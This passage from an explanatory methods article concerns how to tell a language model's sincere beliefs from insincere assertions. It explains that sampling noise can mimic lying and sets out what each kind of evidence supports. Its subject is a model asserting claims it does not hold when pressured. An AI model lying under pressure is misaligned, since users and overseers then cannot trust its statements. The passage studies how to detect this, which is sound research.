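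Random variation can also look like lying. Suppose a model affirms the breach 60% of the time, with or without pressure. If each prompt is sampled once, the two replies will disagree 48% of the time, even though the pressure had no effect. Sampling each prompt repeatedly would show that the rate of affirmation hadn't changed. A fall in that rate from 95% to 5% under pressure would be much better evidence of a lie, provided the model was making an assertion and not playing a role.

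### What the word "belief" can mean

Each kind of evidence permits a different claim about belief:

| Evidence | What a researcher can say |
|---|---|
| Shares under one prompt | How often the model asserts each claim under those conditions |
| Similar shares across prompts, with matched claims | The model has a stable tendency to assert the claim, whether or not it is true |
| A stated probability that predicts decisions | The model acts as if it holds that degree of belief in decisions of this kind |
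| An internal state that changes with the forecast | The state is a candidate for a belief, but may not cause the forecast |
| Stable neutral answers that contradict assertions under pressure | The assertions are probably insincere |

Dai and colleagues need only the first of these to measure how a document changes a model's answers, so calling the shares "belief" is harmless there. The name would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the shares predict the model's decisions or show that its answers are sincere. A direct test would collect sampled answers, stated probabilities and decisions for the same cases, then compare how well the shares and the stated probabilities predict the decisions.
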